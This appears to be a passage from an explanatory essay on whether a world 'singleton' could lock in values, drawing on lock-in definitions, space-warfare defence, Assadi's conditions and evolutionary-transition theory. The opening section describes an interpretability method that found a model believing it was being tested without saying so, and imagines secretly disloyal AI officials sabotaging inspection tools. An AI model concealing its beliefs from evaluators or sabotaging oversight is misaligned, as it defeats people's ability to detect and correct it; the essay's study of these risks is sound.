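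Partial methods are making progress. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another model's internal activity in words, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain much of the original information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers used other methods to check such findings. A dominant institution would need to detect hidden beliefs of this kind. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions.

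A dominant institution would need extremely reliable inspections. If it had a billion AI officials, one in 100,000 became disloyal each year, and inspectors caught 99 per cent of them, about 100 disloyal officials would still escape detection every year. They might do little harm if they were scattered and had different aims, but a great deal if the same flaw had given them all the same aim.

These difficulties do not refute the argument in *AGI and Lock-in*, because a regime without competitors could spend centuries developing better tools and use only AI designs that it could understand. The danger of disloyal AI is greatest before then, because a regime that gained power through AI would probably have built its first systems while racing rivals, without time to wait for good inspection tools. If those systems were secretly disloyal, they could sabotage the tools that might otherwise expose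 them.

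## Can there be a singleton without lock-in, or lock-in without a singleton?

A singleton that could preserve its founders' goals for millions of years might choose not to. Its citizens might keep a government that nobody could overthrow but change its policies. Three features of a singleton can persist or change separately: the supremacy of its top-level agency, the constitution that determines who decides and how, and the values or policies it pursues.

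### Supremacy, constitution and values

Ordinary states show that one body can hold final authority without lock-in. The British Parliament has had the final say in Britain since 1689. In that time it has changed the constitution by extending the vote from a small minority of men to nearly all adults, and it has reversed major policies, such as its protection of slavery.

A constitution can also outlast the policies made under it. In 1896 the US Supreme Court held that the Fourteenth Amendment allowed racial segregation, and in 1954 it held that the same words forbade segregated public schools.

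Values can even outlast the agency that upheld them. In 1644 Manchu armies took Beijing and put their own dynasty, the Qing, in power. China's new top-level agency still chose officials by examining them on Confucian texts, as the previous dynasty had.

If only a singleton's supremacy lasted, nobody could live outside its reach, but its laws might change greatly from one century to the next. If only its values lasted, a revolution would change the rulers but little else. In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill thinks it matters much more whether values persist than whether a particular ruler or regime does.

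### Singletons that can change course

A world republic might have robot police so loyal to its constitution that no general or province could seize power, and still let its voters repeal any law. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an institution can be stable against everything except certain people's decisions. They think it could be good to leave only a few approved ways to change it, such as voting or moral reflection.

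A dictator can also leave the future open by giving up power. The Spanish dictator Franco chose Juan Carlos to succeed him and continue the regime, but after Franco's death in 1975 the new king supported a transition to democracy. However, Spain had democratic neighbours, and many Spaniards wanted to join the European Community, which admitted only democracies. A world dictator would face no such outside influence, and MacAskill adds that such a dictator would never have to hear an opposing view.

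MacAskill therefore counts the rise of a world dictator as persistently path-dependent, even though the dictator might later step down. If, to use invented numbers, the future is worth 60 without a dictatorship and 10 under a permanent one, then a dictator with a 20 per cent chance of stepping down and restoring the full 60 lowers the expected value from 60 to 20, even though the future is still open.

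### Is a republic that may dissolve itself locked in?

If a majority of voters could dissolve the world republic at any election, whether it was locked in would depend on the definition of lock-in. Under Ord's definition, key aspects of the future must be almost impossible to change, so we have to say for whom. The republic would not be locked in for the majority, but it would be for a province that lost every vote and so could never leave.

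Under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, whether the republic's supremacy is locked in depends on how the voters will probably behave. If they had a 1 in 1,000 chance of dissolving the republic in each century, it would almost certainly be gone within a million years. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, the republic would be 99.9 per cent likely to last that long. Its supremacy would then be locked in, even though the voters would be just as free to end it. The voters' values might not be locked in, since they could keep the republic while changing their minds about everything else.

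The republic could create what MacAskill calls persistent path-dependence even if it did not last. If it shared out the stars fairly and then dissolved after 500 years, founding it could still have improved the far future.

Under the definition in *Beyond Existential Risk*, the republic would be locked in if any move towards dissolving it tended to reverse itself, perhaps because voters became afraid of war. Formation Research's broader definition covers any feature that stays stable for a long time, so it could apply to the republic's supremacy but not to its laws. Riedel's 2021 definition covers only singletons based on AGI. If AGI systems enforced the republic's votes, and their goal of obeying the voters never changed, that goal would be locked in while allowing everything else to change.

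### Many powers that nobody can conquer

Lock-in does not require a singleton either. If defending territory became permanently much easier than attacking it, many independent powers could keep what they had for ever. Past defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, ended when attackers found new methods. MacAskill suggests that the advantage might last once technology stopped advancing, especially in space. If settlers could keep the star systems they reached first, those who were most powerful when settlement began would own most of the resources from then on. Auctioning the star systems would instead favour whoever was richest at the time. Owners could later trade or give away their stars, but the result would still depend heavily on the first allocation.

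*Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025) supports this idea for whole galaxies. It considers a war under known physics between two galactic civilizations 2.5 million light years apart. A giant laser could destroy a planet without warning. But the attackers would see their targets as they had been 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive, so defenders in moving habitats would be very hard to hit.

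Projectiles could steer towards the habitats, but one travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from its launch. The defenders would only have to nudge it off course. Invading ships would have to brake, which would reveal them. The essay concludes that a conqueror would usually use more resources than it gained, though one driven by ideology might attack anyway.

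The defenders' advantage depends heavily on distance. Suppose a habitat changes its speed by one metre per second just after the attackers last see it, and their laser can hit 1,000 spots a second, each 300 kilometres in radius. If the laser light arrives five million years later, the habitat could be up to 160 billion kilometres from where they expect it, ignoring gravity. The laser would need about nine million years to sweep the whole area. Between the Sun and the nearest star, the delay is only about eight and a half years, so the habitat could have drifted no more than 270,000 kilometres and the sweep would take 13 minutes.

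According to the essay, defenders would therefore have only a small advantage in wars between neighbouring star systems. This weakens MacAskill's example, because the first settlers of a star system would be much less secure than the first rulers of a galaxy. Wars might continue within a galaxy until one power controlled all of it.

Powers with secure borders could still change internally through elections, coups or changes of heart. But Finnveden and colleagues describe how values might stabilize without anyone planning it. In their scenario, no major technologies remain to be invented and people no longer die of old age. Anyone can easily give AI systems any goal and keep it stable, and the systems compete equally well whatever their goals. No set of values would then have much advantage over the others, and a world of many powers might keep roughly the same mixture of values.

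Independent powers might also destroy one another by accident, and an advantage in war would not protect them from this. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long term future* argues that some dangers, such as self-replicating machines, could end a galactic civilization, and that among hundreds of thousands of independent actors, somebody would almost inevitably unleash one. Even if each of 100,000 settlements had only a one in a billion chance of doing so per century, the civilization would more likely than not be gone within a million years.

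Extinction is lock-in with no agents left, but human extinction might make only the absence of humans permanent, since others could take their place. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization on Earth if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If no other species did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50 per cent. On these estimates, the chance that the region would stay empty is at most about 25 per cent.

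### When a singleton becomes impossible

The absence of a singleton can become permanent. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes three successive chances for one actor to take control: of Earth, of the solar system by capturing most of the Sun's energy, and of the galaxy by settling it first. If nobody succeeds at one stage, the competition moves to the next. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* suggests that a single interstellar settlement would probably lead to uncontrolled expansion and, eventually, independent civilizations across the galaxy.

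The last opportunity to form a singleton might not stay open for long. MacAskill estimates that the Sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light. These craft would be hard to call back, because if one left at 99 per cent of the speed of light and its owners sent a radio message a year later, the message would take 99 years to catch up. Once many independent groups had launched such craft, their descendants might never come under a single government, which would make Bostrom's singleton hypothesis permanently false.

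Scattering would not necessarily make values diverge. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that every expedition could carry the same perfectly preserved values, along with rules for settling differences when two branches met. The same values might then prevail in thousands of galaxies, although nobody could govern them all. Without these safeguards, the expeditions' descendants might come to want very different things, or competition might gradually make them alike.

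### Assadi's three conditions

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away or take up farming, or they died.

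Competition could produce lock-in without a singleton in a similar way. At present, technology changes too fast for the practices best suited to one period to take over completely. Assadi argues that if technology stopped changing, one set of practices might remain the most competitive indefinitely. In space, settlers who used their resources only to make more settlers might slowly displace everyone who wanted anything else. They would all have the same kind of goal, but each would want its own descendants to spread, so they would be rivals rather than a single agency.

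Assadi identifies three conditions that could stop competition from deciding the future.

1. **A world government** could ban practices that were profitable but unwanted. It would be a singleton if it could also defeat every threat and control matters such as taxation. Even so, it would only make a chosen future possible, since it might use its power badly or collapse. One that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only about a thousandth of the next billion years.
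2. **Strong multilateral coordination** could achieve the same without a common ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the scheme themselves. Like a treaty regime, a worldwide version would become a singleton only if it could take up new problems and bind members who objected. Assadi accepts that the line between this condition and a world government may be fuzzy.
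3. **A strong defensive advantage** would let each group ignore its competitors. The sea once gave the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands such an advantage, because farmers had no ships that could reach them. This condition needs no singleton, but it has to last, and the islanders' advantage ended when better ships arrived.

Assadi uses the conditions to calculate a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future. The bound is the product of three probabilities: that there will be no world government, that there will be no strong coordination if there is no world government, and that there will be no strong defensive advantage if there is neither. If these were 60, 70 and 50 per cent, the lower bound would be 21 per cent, provided that humanity survived and kept control of its AI systems.

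The calculation assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions fail. This may be too strong, since competition might happen to favour something people would have chosen anyway. Assadi also says that dismissing such a future takes a set of highly confident beliefs, but being 79 per cent sure of each condition, given that the earlier ones had failed, is enough to bring the bound below 1 per cent. That confidence is hard to justify at the second step, because whatever prevented a world government might well prevent strong coordination too.

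### What a singleton leaves unsettled

Conquest, competition and the example of successful neighbours all change a society from outside. A singleton removes all three from its whole domain at once, so it is the extreme case of insulation from outside change. A defensive advantage insulates a society less, because it stops armies but ideas and migrants can still cross the border.

A singleton also reduces the number of powers whose values have to stay the same. If 20 independent powers each had an 80 per cent chance of keeping their values for a million years, the chance that all of them would do so would be about 1 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a singleton that was as reliable as each of them.

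Voters, heirs, officials or new arguments could still change a singleton from inside. It might suppress them, but if it did not, a single vote could change the course of the whole world. Having one agency at the top therefore makes it easier both to lock in the future and to change it deliberately.

A singleton would have to protect its openness to change in order to keep it. If a world republic had even a 1 per cent chance in each century of abolishing elections for good, it would almost certainly do so within 100,000 years. Finnveden and colleagues note that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from ever being locked in. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy. To remain open for millions of years, a republic would need a similar clause that no majority could ever get round, so it would have to lock in at least its elections.

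## Would a singleton be a major transition in evolution?

A world republic could protect its elections for millions of years only if its officials and provinces never gained by working against it. Living things have solved a similar problem several times. The distant ancestors of an animal's cells lived and reproduced alone, but a skin cell today works for the body and leaves no descendants after the body dies. When independent organisms become parts of a new, higher-level individual in this way, biologists call the change an evolutionary transition in individuality. Some researchers think human society is going through such a transition, and a singleton might seem to be its natural endpoint.

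### How bodies and colonies formed

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry pointed out that organisms that could once reproduce independently have repeatedly become able to do so only as part of a larger whole. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside our cells, descend from free-living bacteria but now multiply only within cells. The book also counts changes in how information passes between generations, such as the origin of language, as major transitions, although these changes need not create a new individual.

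*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) sets two conditions a group must meet to count as a new individual. Its members must depend on one another so completely that they can reproduce only within the group, and they must have so little conflict that the group acts with a single purpose. A cooperative group forms first, then becomes an individual as its members divide the work, come to need one another and develop signals to coordinate.

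Cheats can exploit cooperation by taking the benefits without contributing. Kinship is one solution. By Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping a relative when *rB* > *C*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *B* is what the relative gains, and *C* is what the helper loses. For full siblings *r* is ½, so the gain must be more than twice the loss. The cells of a body all descend from one fertilised egg, so for them *r* is 1. A liver cell that gives up its own reproduction therefore helps copies of its genes in the eggs or sperm.

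Cellular slime moulds live as single cells and gather into a body only in harsh conditions, when some of them die to form a stalk that lifts the others' spores. Unrelated cells can join, and a cheating cell can benefit by staying out of the stalk. West and colleagues report that permanent multicellular life has evolved only where daughter cells stay together after a cell divides.

Members of a group gain by specialising when extra effort on one task brings increasing returns, or when two tasks interfere with each other. For example, some bacteria produce oxygen by photosynthesis, and that oxygen destroys the enzyme they use to capture nitrogen. In several of these species, some cells only photosynthesise and neighbouring cells only capture nitrogen.

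Insect colonies made the transition where offspring stayed to help parents who had mated for life, but some conflict remained. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* discusses worker bees, ants and wasps, which can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. By the usual measure, a worker's relatedness is ½ to her own son and ¼ to the queen's son. Her relatedness to another worker's son is ⅜ if the queen mated once, but close to ⅛ if the queen mated with many males, as honeybee queens now do. A honeybee worker therefore passes on more of her genes if the colony raises the queen's sons instead of other workers' sons, and workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay.

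West and colleagues conclude that in major transitions, the way groups form has mattered much more than policing and other active measures against competition inside them. A world government would have to rely heavily on such measures, because it would unite members who were never close kin.

*Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015) describes another route, in which unlike partners join and fair shares in reproduction limit the conflict between them. A cell passes its mitochondria to its daughter cells, so both partners gain when the cell divides. A superorganism of copied minds would follow the route of close kin, while a federation of states would resemble the union of unlike partners. But the states could outlive their federation, so they would have less stake in its survival than mitochondria have in their cell's.

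Szathmáry lists societies with language as a major transition, partly because language is a new way to pass on information. West and colleagues exclude humans because they think humans meet neither condition for a new individual. The two lists differ mainly because they are based on different definitions of a major transition.

### Twelve thousand years of human society

Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, looked for signs of a transition in archaeological and historical evidence. Carmel and a colleague had earlier studied bodies and insect colonies and found that groups became much larger, their members specialised, and at an early stage the members lost the ability to live apart, which Carmel called inseparability. Carmel applied all three measures to the largest human society of each period.

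| Society | Date | People | Distinct occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hunter-gatherer tribe** | Before 13,000 BC | Hundreds | 2 to 4 |
| **Linked villages in the Levant** | 13,000 to 10,000 BC | A few thousand | 2 to 4 |
| **Uruk, in Mesopotamia** | After 3800 BC | About 40,000 | More than 10 |
| **Unified Egypt** | About 3100 BC | 0.9 million | More than 60 by 1900 BC |
| **China** | 1982 | 1 billion | Thousands in modern economies |

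The largest polity grew about ten-million-fold. Inseparability is harder to document. A few members of a hunting band could leave and start another, since each had most of the necessary skills. Carmel infers that this became nearly impossible with the first cities, because no small group of potters, clerks and weavers could rebuild the society it had left.

The growth in size is weaker evidence for a singleton. By the usual estimate, Han China had about a third of humanity two thousand years ago. China had about 22 per cent in 1982, and India, the most populous country today, has less than 18 per cent. The largest polity has grown since Han times because the world's population has grown, but its share of that population has fallen. Carmel also suggests treating the whole global economy as one society, but trade does not give the world a common decision-maker.

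Human specialisation also developed in a different order. In bodies and insect colonies, the first division is between members that reproduce and those that do not, and it appears in groups of hundreds. Other specialisations come much later. Human societies have thousands of trades but no sterile caste, even among billions of people. Carmel replies that a society can become more complex without genetic changes like those that produced worker ants, because changes in behaviour are enough and culture spreads them quickly.

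Carmel calls the transition a hypothesis and derives four predictions from it. As societies become more complex, they should control their members more closely, meet more of their members' basic needs, and win a larger share of disputes with them. Climate should also have less effect on population as complexity increases. A singleton could contradict the prediction about control, since it needs the ability to intervene but might rarely use it.

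### McShea's four doubts

In *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, McShea (2023) compares human societies with the transitions that produced complex cells, bodies and colonies, and gives four reasons to doubt that human societies are a transition of the same kind.

**Human groups overlap.** Selection can act on a group only if its members have stronger ties with one another than with outsiders. A person may belong to a family, a firm, a church and a tennis club, all with different members, and trade associations cross national borders. McShea compares such groups to a box of chocolates that melt into one another. The objection is weaker against a society that includes everyone, since it has no outsiders, but the provinces and firms within it would still overlap.

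**Societies seldom reproduce.** Selection can favour things that leave more offspring, grow faster or last longer. McShea argues that only reproduction produces complex adaptations at a useful speed, because it tests many variants at once. An aspen grove grown from a single seed can spread over a hillside, but it tries out new variants slowly. Human societies have mostly spread by growing in this way, and have founded few daughter societies. A singleton would be an even poorer candidate for a major transition, because once it ruled its whole domain it would have no rival to outgrow and, in most cases, could not found another singleton.

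**People do not specialise irreversibly.** A firefighter can become a pianist, but a liver cell never becomes a nerve cell, and some ants have bodies built for one task. Almost any small group of people also includes some who can have children, so it could start a new society, while a handful of skin cells could not start a new body. McShea allows that flexible specialisation may work better than the permanent kind, but it does not fit the usual pattern of major transitions.

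**People have kept the parts they need to live alone.** A free-living cell needs equipment to move, feed and defend itself. Cells inside bodies have less of this equipment, and mitochondria have lost many of their ancestors' genes. McShea calls this loss a complexity drain. Human brains may have shrunk over the past few thousand years, but the evidence is inconclusive, and a person can still survive alone in the wild.

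Bostrom imagines a future in which software minds outsource more and more of their thinking, which would be an extreme complexity drain. He wants a singleton partly to protect people from this. A singleton that succeeded would therefore prevent one of the changes McShea uses to recognise a transition.

McShea admits that these judgments are based largely on impressions and proposes ways to collect better data, such as mapping who interacts with whom. McShea also allows that a transition may be in progress, or that humans may have reached a similar result in another way. Carmel's hypothesis could still hold in either case.

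Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, considers the lack of reproduction the most serious objection. The theory of transitions explains a whole's complex adaptations by treating it as one of many competing reproducers. If societies do not reproduce, their members' dependence on one another does not make the explanation apply. A factory town may be unable to survive without the national electricity grid, but that does not make the nation produce daughter nations.

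### The population of one

An equation published by the geneticist George Price in the early 1970s makes the difficulty precise. It separates evolutionary change into selection between groups and change within them. For groups of equal size:

*W̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*Wᵢ*, *zᵢ*) + E(*Wᵢ* Δ*zᵢ*)

Here *zᵢ* is the share of cooperators in group *i*, and *Wᵢ* is the average number of offspring per member. A bar marks an average over the whole population, and Δ marks the change over one generation. The covariance, Cov, is positive if groups with more cooperators leave more offspring. The last term, E, averages the changes inside the groups, weighted by how many offspring each group leaves.

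Suppose each individual has one offspring, plus a bonus equal to the share of cooperators in its group, minus 0.1 if it cooperates. Group A has 80 per cent cooperators and group B has 20 per cent, so members of A average 1.72 offspring and members of B average 1.18. Cooperators do worse than their neighbours in both groups, but most of them live in A, which grows faster. If the groups merged, everyone would get the same bonus, and the cooperators' share would fall because they would have fewer offspring than the rest.

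| | Two groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperators at the start** | 50% | 50% |
| **Selection between groups** | +0.081 | 0 |
| **Change within groups** | −0.016 | −0.025 |
| **Cooperators in the next generation** | 54.5% | 48.3% |

The covariance must be zero when there is only one group, because it is the average of (*Wᵢ* − *W̄*)(*zᵢ* − *z̄*) and a group that makes up the whole population cannot differ from the population's average. The equation then reduces to Δ*z̄* = Δ*z*₁, so all change comes from within the group. Under the same rules, cooperators in the merged group would fall below 1 per cent after about 50 generations.

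The same thing happens if A wins. Once B has died out, A has no competitor to outgrow, and its share of cooperators falls in every later generation. Bodies avoid this outcome because they produce new bodies, which differ from one another and compete in turn. Competition among states could therefore help one of them conquer the world, but it could not keep improving that state once it was the world government. So a worldwide transition would lack the competition among many wholes that favoured past ones.

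However, the equation only accounts for change and does not imply that cooperation must decline. Its term for change within groups includes the effects of laws and teaching. If the merged group punished everyone who did not cooperate by reducing their offspring by 0.15 each, cooperators would have more offspring than non-cooperators, and the share of cooperators would rise to 50.9 per cent. A singleton can have cooperative members, but their cooperation must come from something other than selection between singletons.

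In *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) apply similar reasoning to global environmental problems. They suggest that human evolution has increasingly favoured groups whose culture lets them grow and exploit more resources. Societies usually make rules to protect a resource later, and at their own scale. Fleets hunted whales across the oceans before governments agreed to limit the catch, and fines for pollution are still stronger within nations than between them.

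By this logic, good rules for managing a planet would evolve most readily among many societies that each controlled their own planet. Humanity has one planet, and the rival societies on it gain by extracting more of the resources they share. Waring and colleagues call this the population structure problem. They also note that even a completed human transition would produce a population of cultural superorganisms, which is the opposite of a singleton.

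By their figures, Earth has about 200 nations, each lasting roughly 250 years, and an estimated 300 million companies that last less than 20 years on average. At those rates, about 80 nations and at least 1.5 billion companies would end in a century. Selection therefore acts on far more trials among companies than among nations, though it may favor companies that burn more fuel.

Waring and colleagues do not conclude that global cooperation is impossible. They cite the Montreal Protocol as a global environmental rule that has already emerged, and they acknowledge that existing models leave out foresight. This omission is large because foresight lets governments solve a global problem without first seeing other planets fail to solve it. Those that agreed to protect the ozone layer could study the chemistry, predict the damage and write rules to prevent it.

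Jacob and Pourdavood (2024), in *Humanity as a planetary-scale organism*, are more optimistic about selection at planetary scale. They suggest that humanity, its technology and its economy may form a single organism, and they treat persistence as evidence of selection. In principle, world orders could be tested one after another. After the League of Nations failed, for example, the founders of the United Nations replaced the League Council's unanimity rule with a veto for only five members. But this was a deliberate revision by people who remembered the failure, and such trials are slow. They would also stop if one order became a permanent singleton.

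### Why Bostrom wants to control evolution

Bostrom sees freedom from selection between societies as the main attraction of a singleton. *The Future of Human Evolution* calls conscious beings who still spend time on things that make life worthwhile, such as friendship and art, "eudaemonic agents". Bostrom thinks that if future competition favours beings without these qualities, we could either stop such beings from arising or change the conditions so that eudaemonic agents can compete.

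A society could not rely on preventing unwanted types of mind from arising. It could check every copy of a mind for errors, but it could not foresee everything that might result from learning, enhancement and new combinations of mental modules. To be safe, it might have to ban nearly all change. Unwanted types would also be present from the start, because some people alive today would gladly give up leisure and copy themselves without limit if they could.

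Bostrom therefore prefers to change which traits are rewarded. Taxing outsourced thinking and subsidising eudaemonic minds would cost less than a ban, because outsourcing could continue where it was most useful. A society would not have to eliminate other kinds of beings either. Robots without feelings might produce so much wealth that eudaemonic agents ended up richer, even if their share of the total fell.

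Rivals would outgrow any country that adopted this policy alone. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One subsidises eudaemonic lives and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the other maximises output and grows by 3 per cent. After 500 years the first economy is about 20,000 times its original size but makes up less than 1 per cent of the two countries' combined economy. Its people may be safe and very rich, yet nearly all resources belong to a society that does not share their values. Bostrom counts this as a disaster because of what eudaemonic agents could have done with those resources.

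The policy might fail much sooner, because a government that expected its rivals to overtake it could drop the subsidies while it was still ahead. A singleton would have no rivals to fear, and there would be no higher level at which selection could act against it for producing less.

Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could do this is slightly too strong, because the lasting defensive advantage that Assadi describes would also protect a less productive country. But that country would still lose the race for unclaimed resources unless somebody enforced a fair division of them.

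### Selection inside the singleton

Competition can continue inside a singleton even after its outside competitors are gone, so Bostrom also requires a singleton to control how its own population evolves. This could be urgent in a world of software minds, whose number might double within days. If one illegal copy went unnoticed and the number of copies doubled every five days, there would be about a billion after 150 days, provided they could find enough computers.

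According to *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, natural selection no longer acts on the parts separately once a transition is complete. Cancer is an exception. A mutated cell that keeps dividing despite signals to stop leaves more descendants than its neighbours. After about 30 doublings, it has become a billion cells, enough for a lump roughly a centimetre across. Selection inside the body favours these cells until the body dies.

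Bodies have strong defences against cancer. Damaged cells can destroy themselves, and the immune system kills many that do not. Elephants have about 20 copies of a gene that helps suppress tumours, while humans have one. But these defences evolved because animals that died young of cancer left fewer offspring. A singleton would have no line of ancestors in which weaker defences had already failed. Its designers would have to work out the defences in advance, or learn from failures small enough for it to survive.

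Each new animal also begins as a single cell, so it does not normally inherit its parents' tumours. A singleton that lasted for ever would never make this fresh start. The nearest equivalent would be to reset its AI officials regularly, though this would not remove flaws they had from the start.

A singleton would be worse off than a body in one respect, because a faction that captured a world government could survive the old order and rule in its place. A tumour usually dies with its host, although a few cancers are contagious, such as one that spreads among Tasmanian devils through bites.

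### What competition used to correct

Hanson sees a danger in the freedom from competition that Bostrom values. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he argues that most societies were fairly adaptive until a few centuries ago, meaning their customs helped them survive and spread. Governments were too weak to manage much of life, so competition decided many matters, and societies with harmful customs tended to lose. Stronger government reduces that competition, and customs can then drift as each generation adopts new, untested ones.

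Suppose each of ten independent societies has a 10 per cent chance of adopting a ruinous custom in a given century. The chance that all ten do so in the same century is one in ten billion, and the others could resettle the land of any that failed. A world with one shared culture and the same risk would have an 88 per cent chance of adopting such a custom within 2,000 years, and would then survive only if it recognised the mistake in time.

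Hanson thinks some societies might use better government to reverse their drift, while others might use it to pursue damaging goals more efficiently. He expects this wider spread of results to be adaptive in the long run, after a painful transition. This optimism depends on there being several societies, so that the successful ones can replace the rest. Under a world government, the outcome would depend on the goals that government had chosen.

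Hanson and Bostrom agree about how competition works but want different things from it. A society of joyless workers that outgrew all others would be highly adaptive in Hanson's sense, and it is what Bostrom fears. Competition therefore cannot be relied on to remove everything bad. But it also exposes mistakes that a singleton would want to correct by its own standards, such as a safety rule that makes everyone poorer without making anyone safer. A singleton would have no neighbour without the rule to compare itself with, so it might never learn how much poorer the rule had made it.

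A singleton could recover part of this test by letting its provinces try different policies and comparing the results. Hanson notes that governments often use competition inside their own organisations. Such experiments would work for schools or building codes, but not for rules that have to be the same everywhere, such as who commands the army or how officials choose the next ruler. The singleton's survival would depend mostly on these uniform rules.

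### Does the comparison explain anything?

A world can become a singleton without undergoing a transition in individuality, and such a transition can happen without producing a singleton. A world dictatorship could be a singleton even if its subjects hated one another and could live well without it. If two superorganisms of copied minds, each fully united, divided the Earth and fought over it, each might be a new individual but neither would be a singleton. A single world superorganism might meet both of West and colleagues' conditions if its members could not reproduce outside it and had no conflicting interests. Even then, selection among many such wholes could not have produced its unity.

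The comparison therefore does not explain why a singleton would form or work well. People, like cells, have come to live in larger and more specialised groups, but groups of cells became well-organised bodies through selection among many bodies, and there would be only one singleton. The comparison is more useful as a warning that competition inside a group does not end when the group becomes supreme. A singleton would have to plan ways to control that competition, which bodies evolved through countless failures.

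The theory could apply more directly if singletons spread through space. A singleton might found colonies too distant for it to control, each with a copy of its constitution and each supreme in its own region. These colonies would form a population of singletons with inherited differences, and the between-group term in Price's equation would no longer have to be zero. But the singletons that founded the most colonies would become the most common, whatever they valued, so the competition that Bostrom hoped to end would return on a larger scale.
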